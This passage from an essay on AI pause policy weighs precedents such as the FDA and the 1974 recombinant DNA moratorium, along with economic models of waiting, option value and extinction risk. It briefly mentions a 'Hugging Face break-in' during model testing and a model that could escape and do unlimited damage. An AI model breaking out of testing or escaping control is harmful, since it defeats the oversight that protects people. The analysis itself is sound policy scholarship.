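This is wrong as a general claim about committees. The FDA has had such a power over new drugs for decades. Since 1962 companies have had to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe, and the agency still approved 50 in 2024. It approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women. The FDA also withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 because of worrying animal studies, and it approved little other irradiated food for years. After the World Health Organization judged food irradiation safe in 1981, the FDA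 reviewed more than 400 studies. It allowed irradiated spices in 1983, and fruit, poultry and red meat later.

These committees can be very slow, so that part of Hanson's worry is justified. A company asked the FDA in 1995 to approve a salmon with an added gene that makes it grow faster, and the agency did so only in 2015. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. In 1981 the FDA approved a heart drug expected to save at least 7,000 American lives a year, and European doctors had already been using similar drugs for some time. But the trial that best showed the benefit had come out only that April, so the agency was not to blame for the whole delay.

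Hanson could fairly answer that one drug is not a big social change, and that the FDA has faced outside pressure from patients and from countries that moved faster. Regulators can also learn more while they wait to approve a drug than they could during a global AI pause. Kelsey's doubts about thalidomide were confirmed because other countries were already selling it, whereas no country would be ahead during a worldwide pause. A drug company can test its product on a few hundred volunteers, and a bad drug does not spread to people who never took it. The FDA also knows what evidence to ask for, but OpenAI's outside testers could not determine whether Astra was safe. A regulator who required proof of safety might therefore wait a long time for a test that could provide it.

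The closest precedent for a scientific pause is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes for drug resistance, or genes from cancer viruses, might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved safe.

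The pause lasted about seven months, and in 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by altered bacteria. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from an engineered organism of the kind Berg's group feared. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided the alarm had been a mistake. Even if he was right, it did little harm, because most biologists kept working throughout and the delay probably mattered little to the patients who later used the insulin.

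In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of ordinary residents, including a nurse and a former mayor, who spent months questioning scientists. They recommended that the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

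Hanson's claim therefore fails even for pauses in research, but these pauses were far easier than a global AI pause would be. Berg asked a small community of academics, who mostly knew one another and relied on public grants, to put off a few kinds of experiment. There was no biotechnology industry yet, so nobody lost market share by waiting. The scientists also knew they could make the work safer by weakening the bacteria. AI developers compete for enormous revenues, governments see military value in their work, and there is no agreed safeguard like this that would let everyone resume. Anthropic's 14-day wait, and perhaps the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants, are much more like the 1974 pause than a worldwide halt would be.

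The manufacturer of leaded petrol stopped sales while a committee of experts investigated for some months and then let sales continue, which is the sequence Hanson says we have not seen. The committee's decision was wrong because it had looked for quick poisoning in adults, when the worst damage was slow and affected children. A pause is useful only if the people running it study the right danger for long enough to find it, and they may be under as much pressure to end it early as to extend it indefinitely.

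### Why lists of old panics prove little

Writers who want to calm people about AI often list things that earlier generations feared. The collection in Transformer includes Plato's complaint that writing was a poor way to teach, an eighteenth-century French statesman's worry about people getting their news from papers instead of the pulpit, and 1930s articles warning that radio would keep children indoors. These fears now look silly, and the writers want readers to conclude that fears about AI will too.

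The list is biased because a fear has to look silly to get on it. Suppose people issue 100 warnings about new technologies, and 40 turn out to be sound. A writer could collect 20 of the 60 false ones into an entertaining article in which every warning was wrong. The writer could have made the same list if 80 of the warnings had been sound, because 20 would still have been false. A Transformer reader complained that not every panic is unfounded "simply because it resembles an older one", and said he thinks the critics of social media were right.

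People who favour caution have their own lists, with the same fault. Most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's two reports are there because somebody gave an early warning and the authorities ignored it. Such a list would include asbestos and leaded petrol but not radio. To estimate how often warnings are right, researchers would need to collect all the warnings from some period, and only then look at how they turned out. Hansen and Tickner did not do this, and neither did the critics they examined.

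Even a complete list would miss some successes, because a warning that everyone heeds may leave no evidence of the harm it prevented. We know that Kelsey was right about thalidomide because other countries sold it. If they had all rejected it in 1957, no babies would have been harmed, and thalidomide might now be cited as a useful sedative that timid regulators kept from patients.

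## When mixed costs and benefits justify waiting

People usually have to decide how to respond to a warning before they know whether it is true, and nearly every technology that prompts one would do both good and harm. A government therefore can't decide what to do from mixed effects alone. Even if two technologies have the same expected benefits and harms, it can be right to go ahead with one now and wait with the other, depending on whether people could undo the harm, whether they would learn anything by waiting, and what they would lose in the meantime.

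### What an open choice is worth

Economists first worked this out for wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. A government can leave a valley wild this year and still build a dam next year, but it can't turn a flooded valley back into an old forest. If people may soon learn how much the forest is worth, leaving it alone has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. Economists call this quasi-option value, or option value for short. Even someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome has this reason to wait.

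The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis explains that the argument for waiting requires all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. It also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible. For AI, the most serious irreversible cost of waiting is that some people would die before a cure arrived.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If people could learn what a dam does only by building one, they would learn nothing about its effects by waiting.

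### A worked example

Suppose a technology would bring benefits *B* worth 100. There is a chance *p* of 5% that it would also cause a permanent loss *L* of 1,000. Waiting costs *c* = 10, because the benefits would arrive later. Going ahead now is worth

*B* − *pL* = 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

If waiting is certain to reveal the danger, society drops the technology when it is dangerous and otherwise gets the benefits late. That is worth

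(1 − *p*)(*B* − *c*) = 0.95 × 90 = 85.5.

If waiting reveals nothing, society has simply lost 10, and the result is 40.

Most real cases lie in between. Let *q* now stand for the chance that waiting would detect a real danger, and suppose that it never gives a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 40 + 45.5*q*, which is more than 50 once *q* exceeds about 0.22. So it can be right to wait even if the tests would miss three dangers out of four. In general, waiting beats going now when

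*p* × *q* × (*L* − (*B* − *c*)) > *c*.

This has the same form as the inequality in the first section, with *p* × *q* as the fall in the chance of disaster.

Now suppose the loss is 200 instead of 1,000. Going now is worth 90, so it beats even perfect waiting. Going now is also better if the harm is reversible. If people could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 50, going now would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5. Many of the technologies on the objectors' lists were like this.

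The value of waiting also depends on how often it causes false alarms. If waiting would catch half of real dangers, it is worth 62.75. But if it would also lead people to abandon a harmless technology more than about 15% of the time, going now would be better. Hanson's fear that committees block things forever is a fear that the false-alarm rate would be high.

If the possible loss is large enough, giving up the technology altogether is better than going ahead now. With a 1% chance of losing 100,000, for example, going ahead now has an expected value of −900. Waiting is better than giving it up only if tests would catch at least 91% of real dangers. People who want a permanent ban on superintelligence and people who want a pause may therefore agree about the danger but disagree about how good the tests could become.

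### Adopting a risky technology gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case it causes damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming, but if one is, it is equally likely to strike in any year, so each year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe. In the paper's example, the probability of an eventual disaster starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

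If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* × [*Q*<sub>O</sub> / (*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*<sub>N</sub> / (*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)].

*Q*<sub>N</sub> and *Q*<sub>O</sub> are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the chance each year that the disaster strikes if the technology is disastrous, and *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck forever, which depends on the damage *δ* (as a multiple of the new technology's output), the two growth rates *g*, and the rate *ρ* at which people discount the future.

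Sectors where misuse would do little damage can adopt the technology early, and the others should wait until *μ* is small. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. If every sector switched at once and the disaster came, many would be unable to switch back.

In the example, faster growth from the new technology surprisingly calls for slower adoption. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology. If it grows by 2.6% with the new one, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. At a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits grow too, but a sector that waits a few years loses only the first and smallest of them.

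This holds only if the damage in a stuck sector would exceed everything the new technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster, as most people would expect. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

The model also understates the drawbacks of waiting, because it assumes that the new technology improves, and people learn whether it is dangerous, just as fast when nobody uses it. But AI companies fund much of their research from sales, and they discover many faults through customers' use. The model is therefore a better argument for temporarily keeping AI out of its riskiest uses, which doesn't stop research, than for pausing development. It also leaves out the dangers that most worry people like Yudkowsky, because it assumes that people survive any disaster and can go back to the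 old technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman give a reason to doubt that companies will choose the right speed. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt AI too early. The firms whose use of AI could do the most harm may even adopt it first, since AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on all uses of AI would slow every firm down without changing that order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a government could instead bar AI from the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk has fallen, and let the others use it.

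### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones deals directly with extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). His first model is very simple. Each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up", because he wants to see what the answer depends on.

Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and a 10% gain in consumption is worth that risk. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, which is more than the gain, so people should not use the AI at all.

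If the risk is 1%, people should stop at some point, because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones measures wellbeing by

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−*γ*</sup> / (1 − *γ*),

where *c* is consumption and *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death. A higher *γ* means that extra money loses its value faster. When *γ* = 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. When *γ* = 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

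In his second model, people take a single risk when they adopt AI. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking. "Unlimited wealth" means that consumption becomes infinite at once, and "longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
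|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unlimited wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 7% because, when *γ* = 2, wellbeing today is 6 on Jones's scale and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver about half of that one-point gain anyway. People who risk extinction for unlimited wealth could therefore lose six points or more to gain about half a point.

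Longer lives matter much more because they don't lose value in this way. Halving the death rate would by itself justify an extinction risk of about 25%. So in Jones's model, the strongest argument for taking risks with AI is medical. An objection based mainly on prosperity is weak unless *γ* is close to 1. But that value would also mean accepting a 93% risk of extinction for unlimited wealth, which Jones finds unappealing.

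Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. When *γ* = 2 and people discount the future much less, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy more. If lives get longer, it rises from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure assumes a fixed birth rate, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. When Jones instead fixes the number of births and ignores discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

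These limits apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it, so they do not show that people should go ahead whenever the risk is below the limit. Suppose that *γ* = 2, AI would bring 10% growth and longer lives, and the risk is 25%. If a future without AI is worth 1, going ahead now is worth about 1.06. But if waiting five years would halve the risk, waiting is worth about 1.21. Jones says it may be best to delay AI until safety work has reduced the danger. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code for the best length of pause, and said that the corrected version favours pausing in some cases.

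### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the reversal test, makes the boldest version of the medical argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on someone who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison people often make. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

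He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would live about 1,400 years. Building it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

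Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. Some of these results are below.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year | Risk falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
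| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A simple rule produces these numbers. If *P* is the current risk, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, people should keep waiting as long as

yearly fall in *P* > *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *P*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>.

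The right side is roughly the share of people who die during a year of waiting and so miss their chance of a very long life. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) applied similar reasoning to humanity as a whole, weighing the risk from AI against the other dangers that build up during the wait. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and warned that selfish people who want to survive should accept even higher risks.

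Bostrom's rule is sound, but his death rate is too high for this purpose. He assumes people have 40 years left to live, so he sets the rate at one in 40, or 2.5% a year. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the coming year, whereas his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.75% of the population. The real death rate among people now alive is lower at first and rises as they age. At a rate of 0.9%, which is about right for the next decade, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is more than nine years rather than eight months.

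Discounting future years also lowers the acceptable risk. If people care 3% less about each successive year, a life of 1,400 years counts for about 33 years and one of 40 years for about 18, so the acceptable risk in the choice between now and never drops from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom finds that discounting usually lengthens the best delay, but can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

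His most important assumption is that only people alive now count, as the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, indicates. Extinction would also prevent every later generation, and he acknowledges that his 2003 work, which took them into account, found that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the narrower view as a possible part of a more complex one. This is reasonable, and governments do care more about living citizens than about people in the distant future, but many living citizens also want their grandchildren to have children.

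The best delay differs from person to person. Under Bostrom's rule, someone with ten years left to live should want AI sooner than someone with 60, and people whose lives are miserable should also want it sooner. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay. But not everyone who could gain from faster AI wants it. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, writing at 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, because he fears AI will kill him before he is 65. He reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, although Bostrom says it does not imply support for any particular policy.

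The death toll also helps us judge the mildest proposals. About 2.4 million people die every 14 days. Suppose superintelligence would have saved them all, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by exactly 14 days. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so even if we count only people now alive, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. An objector can doubt that two weeks of tests would achieve even this, but the deaths alone don't show that the wait is too long.

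### When a pause teaches most

Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means that companies should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause before releasing it widely. Pausing at that point lets researchers test the real system instead of only weaker ones, and use its abilities to help make it safe. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause then usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

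This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumed burst of progress. It also depends on people being able to study the finished system safely. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a company's system might do damage before it is released.

When Bostrom adds tests that reveal how risky the system is, there is no longer one best launch date, because people should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. Testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 years to about five in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 years to 4.2 in another. Bostrom says tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, and OpenAI's release of Astra gives some reason to doubt that they are.

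In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) try to model learning both by waiting and by doing. A company in their model decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company may learn about dangers as time passes, as the scale increases, or both. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or takes more of the gains.

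They prove that when a regulator doesn't know what a company knows or wants, the best safeguard is a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up itself and forbids the company to go faster. If a company that likes taking risks goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something important, so the regulator has no reason to push it to go faster. They also show that this is the only such rule that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds work in a broadly similar way.

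A cap has an advantage over a full stop when people learn mostly by doing. In the earlier example, suppose waiting teaches nothing, but a trial at a tenth of full scale would reveal any danger. If harm is proportional to scale, the trial is worth about 82, compared with 50 for going ahead fully. But if even a small trial could cause the whole loss, the trial is worth only 41. Gradual scaling therefore works well against misuse that grows with the number of users, but poorly against a single model that could escape and do unlimited damage.

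### Rivals and badly timed pauses

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator controls the only company. In practice, a rival may go ahead while others wait, which is part of what Cowen meant when he said that people cannot stay on the ground. Suppose, in their example, that waiting would reveal the danger for certain, but a rival might launch first. If the rival's technology is no more dangerous, waiting is still better unless the chance that the rival launches first is above 78%. If a careless rival would double the risk to 10%, waiting is better only if that chance is below about 37%. Rivals therefore weaken the case for waiting, but they overturn it only if they are likely enough to launch first, and that threshold is lower if they are careless.

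For this reason, Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to work on safety. It requires no treaty and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks leads are now a few months at most, so such a pause would be short.

Bostrom also lists ways a longer pause could backfire. If governments pause too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, companies may make a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ends. These risks are plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities, and most of them depend on how governments design the pause. A limit on computing power, for instance, would leave less room for a sudden leap than a ban on releasing models.

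One alternative to waiting is to make companies pay for harm after it happens. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) that this often works better than restricting companies beforehand, depending on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. Like the liability rules that Hanson favours, this approach suits ordinary harms better than extinction.

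Governments can also keep their choices open without delaying anything yet. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue, as Fist and Khan do, that governments should now build the capacity to respond to transformative AI, before they know what response it will need. In terms of the example, a government that trains inspectors and develops better tests raises *q*, the chance of detecting a real danger, before it has to incur *c*.
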